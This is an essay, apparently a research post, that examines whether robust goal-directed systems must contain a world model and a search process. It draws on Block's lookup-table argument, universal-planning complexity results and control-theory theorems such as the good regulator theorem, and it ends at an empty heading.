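The discussion under *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem* produced five cases that seem to satisfy the 2022 premise without containing a world model or a search process. The simplest is a nuclear bomb, which reliably changes the state of distant objects. Flint, who proposed it, immediately doubted that it steers them into a small part of their state space. Eigil Rischel agreed, since a high-entropy outcome is more or less by definition a large part of the state space. Flint's essay excludes the universe as a whole for the same reason, because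 almost all of its possible configurations are already close to maximum entropy.

Whether this repair excludes the bomb depends on how we count states. It does if a state is an arrangement of bricks, because there are vastly more ways to arrange bricks as rubble than as houses. It doesn't if a state is just a list of which of a town's 10,000 buildings are standing, because the bomb then reliably produces one of 2^10,000 possible states. Adam Jermyn, another commenter, suggested that the theorem should require actions specific to the starting situation. This excludes the bomb under either way of counting, since a bomb does the same thing wherever it goes off. The requirement is not very demanding, though, since a thermostat meets it by turning the heating on in a cold room and leaving it off in a warm one.

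The commenter Shmi gave the example of a black hole, which pulls in distant matter but is "mostly all vacuum", with nothing inside to plan with. Its target is small if we count positions, but not if we count microscopic states, since physicists assign a black hole far more entropy than the star that collapsed to form it. Jermyn's condition works better here too, because a black hole's pull does not adjust to a rocket's evasive manoeuvres, and a rocket with enough thrust stays out.

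A virus is harder to exclude because its effect is specific. Flint imagined one that spreads through a large population and leaves everyone coughing. Jermyn replied that it isn't robust, because immune systems adapt and people develop vaccines. That is right in the long run, but it can take a very long time. Smallpox kept circulating for about 180 years after Edward Jenner's first vaccination in 1796, even though vaccination still worked against it. Whether the virus counts as robust depends on how long we wait and what people do about it.

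The same repair handles Flint's scripted attack more neatly. The attack stops working once someone fixes the software flaw it exploits, whereas a system that could model and plan would look for another flaw. But a script containing a hundred separate attacks could still work after ninety-nine fixes, so the robustness requirement needs a size limit like Altair's to exclude every script.

Thane Ruthenis, who proposed adding "robustly" to the premise, meant it in a strong sense. He described a thermostat that could hold a room at the right temperature while a hostile human civilisation tried to cool it. Few ordinary devices would pass this test, but no physical system could withstand every possible attack, and even a person guarding the room would fail against a large enough army. A theorem therefore has to specify which attacks the system must withstand, which amounts to specifying a class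 of environments.

None of these repairs excludes evolution. Flint's last case was an animal species that spreads from its original home and changes the places it colonises. The system is the whole line of generations shaped by natural selection, and the individual animals are like messages it sends out. Its results are specific, since only a tiny fraction of possible genomes would produce an animal that can survive in a given place. They vary with the starting situation, because cold places favour different animals from dry ones. They can also withstand counteraction; for example, resistant bacteria often spread after doctors introduce a new antibiotic.

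Jermyn found this case the most confusing. He said DNA adapted to the world is a kind of world model and natural selection is a kind of very short-sighted planning, but he suspected these were the wrong concepts because they needed so many caveats.

To clarify the difficulty, Flint described a computer that builds simple robots. Each day it finds the robots that collected the most of some resource and deploys more like them. This is evolution, and any model or plan is spread across the computer, the robots and the world. In a second version, the computer uses video from the robots to train a predictor of a robot policy's results, then searches for policies with good predicted results. This version has an obvious world model and search process, and it would be built because it improves the robots faster than the first.

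The comparison suggests adding speed to the premise. If regret counts every failure from the beginning, natural selection does badly, because its successes depend on the deaths of less successful variants. But it is hard to say how fast the system must be. Bacteria can evolve resistance within days, and choosing a deadline because evolution misses it would build the desired conclusion into the theorem. Flint also doubted that every natural process that uses information to choose actions must separate model from search. Engineers have settled on that design, but it may be only one of several that work.

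### Energy

The bomb succeeds through brute force, which none of the definitions above includes. The commenter tailcalled suggested that optimisation occurs only when a system has enough "energy" to control whatever it acts on, literally in the bomb's case and more loosely in markets. Flint agreed that a purely algorithmic account was incomplete. He thought that a general method of modelling and planning, such as an approximation of AIXI (the theoretical agent with the highest possible Legg–Hutter score), would run too slowly on his computer to do anything interesting, even with real sensors and motors attached.

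This shows that having a world model and a search process is not sufficient for controlling distant things. The conjecture claims only that they are necessary, or nearly so, and Flint pointed out that this could still be true. The conjecture's premise is a problem because achieving a goal depends on power as well as information, and a system with plenty of power may need very little information. Regret helps to separate the two, because it compares policies that have the same actions available. If the goal is to flatten a town and every policy can press a button that does so, pressing it gives zero regret, but the task is too easy to reveal anything about the system. Any sealed system eventually runs down, so Flint's essay suggests either assuming an outside energy supply or judging the system only up to some time T.

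*Rationalists are missing a core piece for agent-like structure* (2024) extends the objection to what an agent should represent. The post argues that the usual picture of an agent, which takes in information and uses a model to choose the best action, has no notion of energy. In its example of predicting how some cubes will move, a few numbers describe their positions and motion, but video may contain much more information about scratches and lighting. A model that tries to capture as much information as possible will focus on these details, although the mass a scratch displaces is tiny compared with the cube. The post suggests that an agent should model what carries the most energy, but concedes that a network trained on pictures has no direct access to energy.

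Commenters replied that most energy is unusable anyway, like the heat in the oceans, and that the laws of physics can be part of the environment without changing the general framework. Neither reply removes the difficulty about the cubes, but that difficulty concerns which details a world model should contain and is no reason to think that a capable system could do without one.

### How varied the environments must be

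Altair's wall-follower succeeds because the corridors of a loop-free maze branch like a tree. If you keep your left hand on the wall, you go down each branch, come back out and continue to the next, walking along every corridor at most twice, so you must reach the exit. The rule needs no map because every maze in the class has this structure. It also succeeds because Altair counts only whether the policy eventually gets out. If the policy had to run the same maze twice and was scored on speed, the wall-follower would go down the same dead ends on the second run, while a policy with a record of the first run could skip them.

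The wall-following rule can fail in a maze with loops, because a wall-follower can circle an isolated block of wall forever. Widening the set to include every possible environment, however, makes good performance impossible. Suppose a box has two buttons and a light. You make three presses, choosing either button each time, and want the light to come on as often as possible. In each environment, a fixed rule determines whether the light comes on after each press, and the rule can depend on the entire sequence of presses so far. There are 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 possible sequences of one, two or three presses, so there are 2^14, or 16,384, such rules.

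If all the rules are equally likely, every policy averages 1.5 lights, whether it plans carefully or presses at random, because the next press always turns on the light under exactly half of the rules that remain possible. This is a small case of a no-free-lunch theorem. David Wolpert and William Macready published the best-known version in 1997, showing that all search algorithms perform equally well when averaged over all possible objective functions, provided they never try the same point twice.

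A regret bound doesn't help distinguish the policies. Someone who knew the rule in advance would average about 2.48 lights, nearly one more than any policy achieves. Compared with the best policy that has to discover the rule, every policy has zero regret. The bound therefore excludes either all the policies or none, depending on the comparison, so we can't infer anything about their structure from it.

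Now suppose that each button either always works or never does, so there are only four possible rules. You average 2 lights by starting with the left button, staying with it if the light comes on and switching if it doesn't. Always pressing left still averages 1.5, and knowing the rule in advance would give 2.25. Watching the light is useful now because the first press provides evidence about the second.

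The real world has similar regularities, and Wentworth's rules allow a proof to rely on them. Because physical laws are the same at every place and time, what a system learns in one place can help it in another. Because influences travel at a finite speed, it can ignore most of the universe when predicting nearby events over the next few minutes. The Legg–Hutter weights rest on a different assumption, that simple environments matter more, which also makes some policies score better than others. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) notes that the same formula can be used with a narrower class of environments.

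Even in environments with these regularities, success can depend on luck. A safe that opens only to a random forty-digit code obeys the usual laws of physics, but modelling won't reveal the code to a system that can only try combinations. A theorem has to exclude such environments, give them little weight, or compare the policy with one that doesn't know the code either. The environments it covers also have to be varied enough that simple fixed rules fail.

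Even then, it may not establish much about what is inside the system. A nineteenth-century method for mazes with loops is to mark each passage as you enter it and never take a passage with two marks. This always finds the exit and requires a record of where you have been, but the record is kept in chalk on the floor of the maze, outside the person walking through it.

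## Lookup tables and limits on the size of the system

A lookup table needs no record of a maze, not even an external one such as chalk marks on the passages, because someone has already worked out an action for every case. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, mentioned the idea in passing in 1956, and *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), by the philosopher Ned Block, gave it its first full treatment.

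### A table that matches any agent

Block argued against the view that intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly to whatever anyone types. People can type only so much in an hour, so the number of possible hour-long conversations is finite. A huge team of programmers could in principle list every conversation in which the second party's replies are sensible. A machine with this list finds the conversations that begin with a judge's first sentence, picks one at random and types the second sentence of that conversation. After each new remark from the judge, it keeps only the conversations that match everything typed so far and picks again. The machine can discuss anything for an hour, but Block thinks it "has the intelligence of a toaster".

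The argument does not depend on typing. Block imagines Martians whose eyes transmit only grids of black and white dots. They can receive only finitely many sequences of these grids in a given time, so programmers could list a response to each. A robot that used the list would act just as a Martian would.

The general version is easy to count. If a system can receive k different observations and runs for T steps, a complete table needs one row for every history of up to T observations:

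k + k² + … + k^T = (k^(T+1) − k) / (k − 1).

A robot with two on-off sensors has four possible observations. Over ten steps, its table needs 1,398,100 rows. If the robot can move in four directions, each row takes two bits, and the whole table takes up about 350 kilobytes.

To fill in the table, we take any policy, present it with each history and write down its action. The robot's own past actions don't need separate rows, because its earlier observations determine them. If the policy makes random choices, each row can hold probabilities instead. The table behaves exactly like the original policy in every environment that lasts ten steps, so any regret bound that excludes the table also excludes the agent it copies.

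*Behaviorism and Psychologism*, a later article with nearly the same title as Block's, disputes his conclusion, arguing that the evidence that his machine lacks intelligence lies in its linguistic behaviour, not its internal processes. That dispute is about what deserves to be called intelligent, so the conjecture still has to deal with the robot's table, which by construction produces the same behaviour as the agent.

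### Who made the table

Garrabrant replied that something agent-like had to produce the table. Block accepts something similar about his own machine. If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of it and put it on the list. Block compares the machine to a two-way radio, which also gives sensible replies that come from someone else. But the person at the other end of the radio hears the question, whereas the programmers finished their work before the judge typed anything.

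But Block adds in a footnote that the machine would be just as unintelligent if a "cosmic accident" had produced it. An accidental table has no agent in its history, so here too Garrabrant's claim holds only with the word "probably". That qualification is easily enough, because if we fill in the robot's table at random, the chance of matching a given agent in every row is about 1 in 10^841,740.

A more serious weakness of the reply is that it proves too little about systems people build. Every such system has people in its causal history, and people are agents, so Garrabrant's longer conjecture is true of a calculator, a chess table and a neural network, whatever is inside them. Block considers the related objection that any machine's intelligence really belongs to its programmers. He answers that a machine with general mechanisms for learning and solving problems has intelligence of its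 own, just as a child's intelligence is not its parents'. We have to look inside the machine to apply this distinction. The fact that engineers can plan doesn't tell us whether a network they trained contains a planner.

### Limiting the length

Block's machine is too large to exist. He works from an estimate of 10^30 grammatical English sentences of twenty words and supposes, "utterly arbitrarily", that 10^15 of them make sense. A conversation of a hundred sentences then gives 10^1500 possible strings, far more than the number of particles in the universe. Block says the size is irrelevant to his argument, because his opponents make a claim about the concept of intelligence, and one logically possible counterexample refutes it. But size matters for the agent-like structure conjecture, which is about systems that training or evolution might produce.

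Altair proposed capping the description length of the policies. The robot's table shows how strong the cap can be. At twenty steps the table takes up about 370 gigabytes, which fits on a laptop, but at thirty steps it takes up 384 petabytes.

With the cap, the conjecture no longer infers structure from behaviour alone. The philosopher Daniel Dennett suggested a similar amendment to Block, that an intelligent system must produce its replies without an exponential explosion of search. Block replied that this concedes his point, since it places a condition on what happens inside the system. Altair's cap also constrains the program's internals, because two programs with identical behaviour can have different lengths. The conjecture would still be informative, because it would derive a detailed structural fact, such as the presence of a world model, from behaviour and a much cruder structural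 fact that is easier to measure.

Block also lists ways to shrink his machine without making it smarter. Instead of whole conversations, it could store a branching tree with one reply to each remark the judge might make. The number of branches then depends only on the judge's fifty sentences, which on the same figures gives about 10^750. The programmers could restrict the conversation to Basic English, which has 850 words. They could also aim to match an ordinary person, who misreads sentences and gets bored, and combine a few trees with tricks like those of ELIZA, a 1960s program that imitated a psychiatrist by spotting key words. These savings only postpone the combinatorial explosion, but Block suspects that they might postpone it for long enough. A length limit loose enough to allow a planner might therefore also allow a mixture of tables and tricks.

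### Universal plans

Researchers on robot planning had a practical version of this argument in the 1980s. A classical planner takes a starting state and a goal and returns a list of actions, which is of little use if a baby knocks over the blocks the robot is stacking. Schoppers (1987), in *Universal Plans for Reactive Robots in Unpredictable Environments*, proposed a plan that specifies only the goal and gives a reaction for each possible situation. He thought of a single universal plan as a compact representation of every classical plan.

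Matthew Ginsberg, in *Universal Planning* (1989), doubted the word "compact". Suppose a robot has n on-off sensors and a on-off actuators. It can be in 2^n situations, and in each one it can choose among 2^a combinations of actions, so the number of universal plans is (2^a)^(2^n). Ginsberg then counts the electronic circuits that could store them. A gate has two binary inputs and one output, which allows 16 kinds of gate. In a circuit of g gates, each of the 2g gate inputs and each of the a actuators takes its signal from one of the g gates or n sensors. The number of circuits is therefore at most

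16^g (g + n)^(2g + a).

With 20 sensors and one actuator, there are 2^1,048,576 universal plans but fewer than 2^1,013,000 circuits of 30,000 gates, so almost all the plans need more than 30,000 gates. With 30 sensors, almost all need more than 20 million. Ginsberg gives the growth as roughly 2^n, where n is the number of sensors. Solving his formula gives somewhat fewer gates, but the growth is still exponential.

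The counting argument shows that most tables cannot be compressed, but most tables are also useless. Ginsberg accepts that a particular plan might need far fewer gates than average. He also notices that a computer running a planner is a collection of gates, so the argument seems to show that planning is impossible too. He answers that people evidently do work out what to do, and that a machine might do the same if its environment behaves predictably. The counting argument therefore does not settle whether good policies for a regular world are compressible, and Altair's length limit depends on whether they are.

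Ginsberg's example turned out to be a poor one. He considered stacking nine lettered blocks to spell "fruitcake", which involves more than 9! (362,880) arrangements. Nils Nilsson, another AI researcher, had already built a universal plan for the task by adding sensors that reported how much of the word was finished and which block to move first. Ginsberg objected that the sensors solved most of the problem. David Chapman's reply, *Penguins Can Make Cake*, then described a program called Blockhead that solves the problem efficiently.

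A short rule is enough to build the tower. At each step, the system finds the part of the tower that is already correct from the bottom up. If the next block and the top of that part are both free, it puts the block there. Otherwise, it takes any free block that is outside the correct part and sitting on another block, and puts it on the table. This rule works from every starting arrangement, including after a baby knocks over the tower.

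### The theorem

*On the Size of Reactive Plans* (Jonsson and Bäckström, 1996) replaced the average over all plans with a theorem about specific planning problems, and *Towards Efficient Universal Planning* (Jonsson, Haslum and Bäckström, 2000) gave a fuller version. In this setting, a world consists of facts that are each true or false, and actions that require some facts and change others. A universal plan takes the current state and returns a permitted action, "goal reached" or "give up". It may return "goal reached" only when the goal holds.

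Their weakest condition on such a plan is acceptance-completeness, which requires that from any state where the goal is reachable, following the plan one action at a time eventually reaches it. The route can be arbitrarily long, and the plan doesn't have to recognise states from which the goal is unreachable.

They also require the plan's size, including its working memory, to grow at most polynomially, meaning no faster than some fixed power of the size of the world's description. The same limit applies to the time it takes to choose an action. For a world with 100 facts, the cube of that number is a million, while a complete table needs 2^100 rows, or about 10^30.

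The theorem is that some families of worlds have no universal plan that meets both limits and is acceptance-complete, unless the "polynomial hierarchy" collapses. The hierarchy sorts problems into levels. Near the bottom is NP, which contains problems whose solutions are quick to check, such as finding true-or-false values that satisfy a list of constraints. Problems at higher levels alternate between "is there" and "for every", as in "is there a move that works whatever the opponent does next?" The hierarchy would collapse if, above some level, extra alternations added no difficulty. Most complexity theorists believe this doesn't happen, but nobody has proved it, so the theorem is conditional.

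The proof encodes a hard problem in the starting state. The problem is to set n variables to true or false so that they satisfy a list of constraints. Each constraint has the form "at least one of these three holds", where each of the three sets one variable to true or false, so there are at most (2n)³ = 8n³ possible constraints. Jonsson and Bäckström build one world for each n, where each action either fixes a variable as true or false or ticks a constraint that the fixed variables satisfy. The goal is to have every possible constraint ticked. To pose a particular problem, we start with a tick beside each constraint that isn't part of it. The goal is then reachable exactly when the problem has a solution.

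No action undoes another, so a run can't last more than 8n³ + 2n steps, or 8,020 for ten variables. A small, fast and complete universal plan for this world would therefore solve every problem with n variables quickly, because we could put the world into the starting state for that problem, follow the plan and see whether it reaches the goal. Richard Karp and Richard Lipton had already proved that if small programs of this kind exist for every n, even if no procedure could find them, the hierarchy collapses to its second level.

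Jonsson and colleagues therefore stress that the result covers any mechanism. Even an agent with unlimited time to prepare could not write a small, fast plan for these worlds, because none exists. The worlds are also fairly simple, since every action has at most two preconditions and every solution is short. An earlier theorem by Bart Selman had ruled out small, fast plans that always take the shortest route, and this one rules them out even when longer routes are allowed.

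The result rules out planners as well as lookup tables. If the environment class contained all these worlds, no policy would pass a filter with both limits and a strict performance threshold, and the agent-like structure conjecture would have nothing to apply to. A theorem that uses both limits therefore needs environments where some good policy is both small and fast. Jonsson and Bäckström describe one such group, in which a planner can find the shortest plan in polynomial time. The planner can then recompute that plan at each step and take its first action.

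### Size against speed

If we drop either limit, we can easily build complete universal plans. Without a limit on size, we can store the right action for every state in a tree of yes-or-no questions, with one level for each fact. The tree has exponentially many branches, but each decision in a world with 100 facts takes only 100 questions. Without a limit on time, we can use a single short program for every world. It searches for the shortest plan, takes the first action, discards everything else and starts again. It needs only a modest amount of memory, but each decision may take exponentially long.

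The second program has to find the *shortest* plan. Suppose the goal is to open a door, and a lamp's switch is irrelevant to it. A planner that accepts any correct plan might choose to flick the switch and then open the door, whether the lamp is on or off. Because the program takes only the first action before replanning, it would then flick the switch forever and never open the door.

Altair's cap restricts a program's length but not its running time, so it admits the slow search. This helps the conjecture, because such a program contains a description of the actions, a search and a test for the goal. But the cap also admits a short program that computes an entire lookup table in its first step and then only reads from it. The limit that Jonsson and colleagues place on working memory excludes this program. A limit on time alone favours the table, because reading a stored answer takes far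 fewer steps than a search.

Real systems usually combine lookup tables with planning. Schoppers's *In Defense of Reaction Plans as Caches* (1989) described stored reactions as a way to gain speed by using more space, "the classic time-space trade-off". *Ginsberg Replies to Chapman and Schoppers* (1989) separated plans that cover every situation from those that cache actions for only some. One entry in a partial cache might be an instruction to run the planner. A robot with this kind of cache may plan very rarely, and how much agent structure it has depends on whether we count the planning code it contains or how often it runs that code.

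A theorem therefore has to specify how to weigh a program's length against its running time. In the 1970s, Leonid Levin proposed a measure of complexity that adds the logarithm of a program's running time to its length in bits, so that doubling the time adds one bit. By this measure, the ten-step table has a complexity of about 2.8 million bits. A search program of 100,000 bits would have a lower complexity even if it ran for 2^1,000 steps. A robot that has to brake within a tenth of a second needs a measure that gives running time much more weight.

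The number of actions taken in the world is a third resource. Jonsson and colleagues also studied "symmetric" problems, in which any action can be undone, and found a tiny universal plan for them that chooses its next state at random from those one action away. If the goal is reachable, the plan will almost certainly reach it eventually. If it hasn't done so after a very large number of steps, it gives up, and the goal is unreachable with a probability we can set as high as we like. Each decision is fast, because the plan only looks one action ahead and checks for the goal, and never compares courses of action.

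The system can take an extremely long time to reach its goal. With 20 facts, the general bound on the average number of actions is 2^59, which would take about 18,000 years at a million actions per second. Typical problems may be much easier. In a comparison between a randomised planner of this kind and a conventional one, Graphplan, neither was consistently faster. In worlds where mistakes are reversible, a premise that requires only eventual success therefore allows a system that barely plans, even with limits on both its size and its thinking time. A premise that measured regret against a deadline would exclude such a system.

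### Larger environment classes

Altair's other way to exclude tables was to enlarge the environment class. This works if we fix the table first, because for any finite table we can find environments it was not built for. But Altair's basic formalism fixes the class first, and if that class has finitely many possible histories, we can write a table that covers all of them.

The effect on a lookup table depends on how the class of worlds grows. The robot's table already covers every ten-step history of its four observations, so adding more ten-step worlds leaves no gaps. The table might choose badly in the new worlds, because the same history can call for a different action there, but so might the agent it copies. Extending the run by one step requires another 4,194,304 rows, and adding a fifth possible observation brings the ten-step total to 12,207,030. Tables do badly as the class grows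 because they need many more rows, so this reply works only if we also stop the table from growing.

Block anticipated this reply too, in the form of a Turing test with no fixed length. He pointed out that people can't pass a test lasting five hundred years either. A person's memory is finite, and a machine might exploit this by storing conversations that loop back to the start after a thousand years. The claim that a person would carry on indefinitely with more memory and no distractions is about the person's internal mechanisms, so no behavioural test can establish it. A theorem can't require success in every larger class of environments, because no finite system would pass. It could compare how quickly the performance of different systems of fixed size declines as the class grows. Altair mentions putting the size of the environment class into the limit, but does not work this out.

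### What a short program may lack

Suppose a theorem settles all of this and leaves only systems too small to store their answers. Altair hopes that the regularity these systems exploit is agent structure, but it can be a regularity in the right answers rather than in how the world works.

The fruitcake rule, for example, contains the word "fruitcake" as a list of letters, and changing the list changes the tower, so the rule arguably represents its objective. But it never predicts the result of a move or compares two plans. Someone had to understand blocks to write the rule, but none of that understanding needs to be in it.

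Block tells a chess story that a colleague assured him was true. Jones plays two grandmasters at once, taking Black against one and White against the other. He copies the first grandmaster's opening move in the other game, copies the reply back, and continues until both games end. He is certain to score one point out of two, although he needn't know the rules of chess. His method can be described in one sentence because his opponents do the thinking, which a limit on Jones's own size doesn't count.

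Block also describes a computer that imitates a person by calculating the movements of every particle in their body. It has no table of responses, and it uses the same equations whether the imitation lasts an hour or a decade. If the person plans, the simulated particles presumably contain planning too, but the program's own parts are positions, velocities and laws of motion. Block thinks this machine is arguably unintelligent, though he admits he has not fully made the case. To apply the conjecture to this machine, we have to decide whether a planner inside a simulation counts as part of the system's structure. Counting it seems reasonable, but then we can't find the structure by looking for a planning module in the code.

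Neural networks raise the same problem in practice, since some play strong chess without any explicit search. Limits on length might even work against separating goals from knowledge of the world. If a system has only one goal, code that mixes the two can be shorter because it can leave out everything irrelevant to that goal. But a system that has to pursue many goals can store its knowledge of the world once and combine it with each goal, which takes less space than a separate set of reactions for every goal.

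## World models: the theorems from control theory

Control theory, the mathematics of keeping machines on target, has two results from the 1970s that have sound proofs but don't establish the world-model part of the conjecture. They seem to show that a system must contain a model of whatever it controls, even if it has only one goal, but "model" means much less in them than it does in the conjecture.

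### The good regulator theorem

Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, wanted to show that anything that regulates successfully has to model what it regulates. Their set-up has three variables. S is the state of the system, and each state has a fixed probability. R is the regulator's action. Z is the outcome, which the first two determine through a function ψ, so that Z = ψ(R, S). The regulator's policy is P(R | S), the probability of each action in each state. Success means making the entropy, or unpredictability, of the outcome,

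H(Z) = −Σ P(z) log₂ P(z), summed over all outcomes z,

as small as possible. It is zero if the outcome is always the same.

Suppose a regulator controls the temperature of a greenhouse, in degrees Celsius, and cold, mild and hot days are equally common.

| Action | Cold day | Mild day | Hot day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat | 20 | 30 | 40 |
| Do nothing | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Cool | 0 | 10 | 20 |

A regulator that heats on cold days, does nothing on mild days and cools on hot days gets 20 degrees every time, so the entropy of the resulting temperature is zero.

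The theorem is that in the simplest optimal regulator, the action is a function of the system's state. The proof has two steps. First, if the regulator tosses a coin on cold days to decide between heating and doing nothing, the temperature is 20 with probability 5/6 and 10 with probability 1/6, which gives an entropy of 0.65 bits. Always heating would lower the entropy, because moving probability from a less likely outcome to a more likely one always does. The same argument applies to any regulator that randomises between actions with different outcomes in the same state, so no optimal regulator does this.

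Second, an optimal regulator might still randomise between actions with the same outcome, such as switching on either of two identical heaters. Conant and Ashby call such regulators "unnecessarily complex". Always using the same heater leaves the entropy unchanged and gives a single action for each state.

From this they concluded that the regulator's actions are a mapped version of the system's states, and that the brain must therefore model its environment.

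### An empty model

Suppose the greenhouse has a fourth action, closing an insulated shutter that keeps the temperature at 20 degrees in any weather. A regulator that closes the shutter every day keeps the temperature's entropy at zero and never randomises. Its action is a constant function of the weather, so you can't learn anything about the weather by observing it. The regulator still satisfies the theorem, even if someone has bolted the shutter in place.

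Harwood makes the same point in *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* (2024), and does not think it makes sense to call such a regulator a model. He says that depending deterministically on the system's state is at most a necessary condition for modelling it. Wentworth gives the opposite example in *Fixing the Good Regulator Theorem* (2021). A regulator that simply outputs the state it receives also counts as a model, however complicated the system is. The standard criticism is therefore that Conant and Ashby proved only that a simplest optimal regulator is deterministic. They also assumed that the regulator sees S perfectly, which leaves it nothing to infer.

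Conant and Ashby remarked that one could seemingly make almost any claim about models true by adjusting the definitions, but they thought their own case was natural enough to be worth stating. Others have looked for a better definition of a model. In *A “Good Regulator Theorem” for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) point out that artificial life researchers have built many systems that perform tasks with no apparent model. They take this as a sign that the original theorem does not easily extend beyond its restricted set-up, and they develop the intuition behind it differently.

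The theorem's conclusion is about P(R | S), which describes behaviour, so it can't distinguish the two chess programs. Requiring the "simplest" regulator doesn't help either, since this only rules out pointless randomness. A lookup table with a billion rows can be as simple in this sense as any other regulator. The conclusion also depends on exact optimality. A greenhouse regulator that fails to heat on a random 1% of cold days has an entropy of only 0.03 bits, but it isn't deterministic and the theorem doesn't apply to it.

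The regulator's choice of mapping reveals a little more about the environment. Harwood writes that the best regulator does not depend on how likely each state is, whereas Conant and Ashby say that the mapping changes as the probabilities change. Conant and Ashby are right whenever no regulator can keep the outcome constant. Suppose mild days always give 10 degrees and hot days always give 20, but on cold days the regulator can choose either. It minimises entropy by choosing whichever temperature is already more common, so we can tell from its choice on cold days whether there are more mild days or hot ones. Later theorems recover much more about the environment from a policy, and some of them need only a bound on its regret.

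### Wentworth's repair

Wentworth first gives the regulator an observation X instead of the state itself, and has it maximise expected utility instead of minimising entropy. After observation x, the expected utility of action r is

Σ P(s | x) U(r, s), summed over all states s.

The observation enters this formula only through the posterior P(s | x), the probability of each state given what the regulator saw. The simplest optimal regulator therefore responds in the same way to any two observations with the same posterior. Wentworth wasn't sure whether this would also hold for entropy, where the best response to one observation can depend on the responses to others, as it did on the cold days above. Harwood later proved an entropy version for a regulator with imperfect knowledge, in *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem*.

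This still shows only that the regulator behaves *as if* it had worked out the posterior. To show something about its internal structure, Wentworth splits the information into two parts. The regulator first sees X and stores some of that information in a memory M. It then receives Y, which determines the game it has to play, and chooses an action using only M and Y. The memory must hold as little information as possible.

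For example, a forecaster observes the weather in the morning and writes a note. In the evening, the forecaster has only the note and is offered one of two bets on whether it will rain the next day. In the even bet, the forecaster names "rain" or "dry" and wins £1 if right or loses £1 if wrong. The risky bet wins £1 if it rains and loses £4 if it doesn't, and the forecaster can decline it. It is worth accepting only if the chance of rain is above 0.8.

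| Morning observation | Chance of rain | Even bet | Risky bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falling barometer | 0.9 | Rain | Accept |
| Storm on the radar | 0.9 | Rain | Accept |
| Thick cloud | 0.6 | Rain | Decline |
| Clear sky | 0.2 | Dry | Decline |

The barometer and the radar give the same posterior, so the best choice in each bet is the same for either instrument. An optimal forecaster could write a different note for each, but this would not improve its choices, so a forecaster with minimal memory writes the same note for both.

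The barometer and the cloud give different posteriors, and the best choice on the risky bet is different after each. If the forecaster wrote the same note for both, the choice would be wrong after one of them, so an optimal forecaster has to write different notes. The clear sky needs a third note because it changes the best choice on the even bet. Two observations therefore share a note exactly when they have the same posterior. In this sense the memory encodes the posterior. The same proof works for any number of observations and games.

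Each of Wentworth's four conditions is needed:

- The regulator must be exactly optimal. If the risky bet came up only once in a thousand evenings, a forecaster who always declined it would lose at most £0.0005 per evening on average and could use one note for the first three observations.
- Some information must arrive later. A forecaster who knew in the morning which bet was coming could decide immediately and write down only the decision.
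- The later information must be able to select many different games. For any two posteriors, there has to be a game in which they call for different actions. With only the even bet, "rain" and "dry" would be enough.
- Memory must be as small as possible. Otherwise the forecaster could keep a photograph of the sky and a copy of every instrument reading. The posterior could still be worked out from these, but nothing would require the forecaster to separate it from the rest.

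Wentworth also assumes only one optimal strategy, but he says this is mainly to simplify the proof. The set-up itself requires that the morning's observation affect the bets only through the weather.

Unlike the original theorem, this one has a conclusion about structure. Two forecasters who always place the same bets can keep different notes, and the theorem determines what the one who stores less must record. But it relies on structural assumptions, namely that there is a separate memory and that this memory holds as little as possible. Altair's limit on description length plays a similar role.

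The theorem also leaves open how the memory represents the cases it distinguishes. The three notes could read "A", "B" and "C", and the forecaster could look up each bet in a table with six entries, without any probability appearing anywhere. The system's state also doesn't change over time. The posterior describes how things are, whereas the conjecture needs a model that predicts how the environment will respond to actions. In Wentworth's set-up, that knowledge belongs to the part of the regulator that turns notes into actions, and the theorem does not constrain that part's structure. Work on memory under partial observability covers the case where the state changes and the agent acts repeatedly.

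One commenter on Wentworth's post took the result to imply that neural networks trained on complex real-world tasks will build and use internal models. The theorem can be applied to a network by treating the training data as X, the weights as M and each new input as Y. But ordinary training doesn't find exactly optimal policies or minimise the information in the weights, so the theorem doesn't prove that a network contains a model, though it might give us a reason to expect something like one. Wentworth compares his argument to the idea that a tight bottleneck can force a trained system to do its own optimisation, but he proves nothing about search here.

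### The internal model principle

Conant and Ashby thought that a regulator driven only by its own errors could never remove all variation. In their example, a cow's blood has to cool before the reflex that warms it responds. But a controller that contains the pattern of a regular disturbance can prepare for what comes next. Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham published the best-known theorem about this, the internal model principle, in 1976.

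Suppose a room without heating settles 10 degrees below its target, and a heater adds k degrees for every degree of error. The room then settles at an error of 10/(1 + k) degrees, which is 1 degree for k = 9 and 0.1 degrees for k = 99. The error never reaches zero, because with no error the heater would switch off. A better controller sets the heat according to a running total of past errors. When the error reaches zero, the total stops changing and the heat stays on. Engineers call this part an integrator. It is a model of a constant disturbance, in that its value stays the same until an error changes it.

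A sinusoidal disturbance needs more than a constant. Imagine a crane that tries to hold a load still while waves push it back and forth every six seconds. The controller acts once a second, and the push goes 1, 1, 0, −1, −1, 0 and then repeats. These are points on a sine wave, and each one follows from the previous two:

d(t+1) = d(t) − d(t−1).

The load's displacement is e(t) = d(t) + u(t), where u is the controller's correction, and the controller receives only e. To hold the load still, u must always be the opposite of d. But while the load is still, e is zero and the controller learns nothing new, so it has to produce the sequence −1, −1, 0, 1, 1, 0 by itself. This controller does so:

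u(t+1) = u(t) − u(t−1) − [e(t) − e(t−1)].

The first two terms are the rule the wave follows, and the bracket adjusts the correction when the load moves. For any wave with this period, the error is zero after the first two steps.

The controller "contains a copy of the disturbance's dynamics" in the sense that, when nothing corrects it, its state changes by the same rule as the disturbance. The wave's period is built into the rule, so if the period changed to seven seconds, the load would keep moving. The controller gets the wave's height and timing from the early errors. It contains nothing about water or ships. The textbook chapter *Output regulation and internal model principle* opens with a harder problem, in which the output has to follow a sine wave despite an unknown constant disturbance. By the same reasoning, a robust controller for that problem needs both an oscillator like the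 crane's and an integrator.

The crane could also play a precomputed list of corrections without measuring anything. But if its motor were 5% weaker than expected, 5% of each push would always go uncorrected. With the feedback controller, each new error would be only 5% of the difference between the previous two, so the errors would quickly shrink towards zero. *The Internal Model Principle of Control Theory* (Wonham, 2018) therefore divides the principle into two claims. If a controller achieves perfect regulation and receives only the error, it must contain an internal model. If it keeps achieving perfect regulation when the system's parameters change slightly, it must both use error feedback and contain an internal model.

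### Why the copy exists

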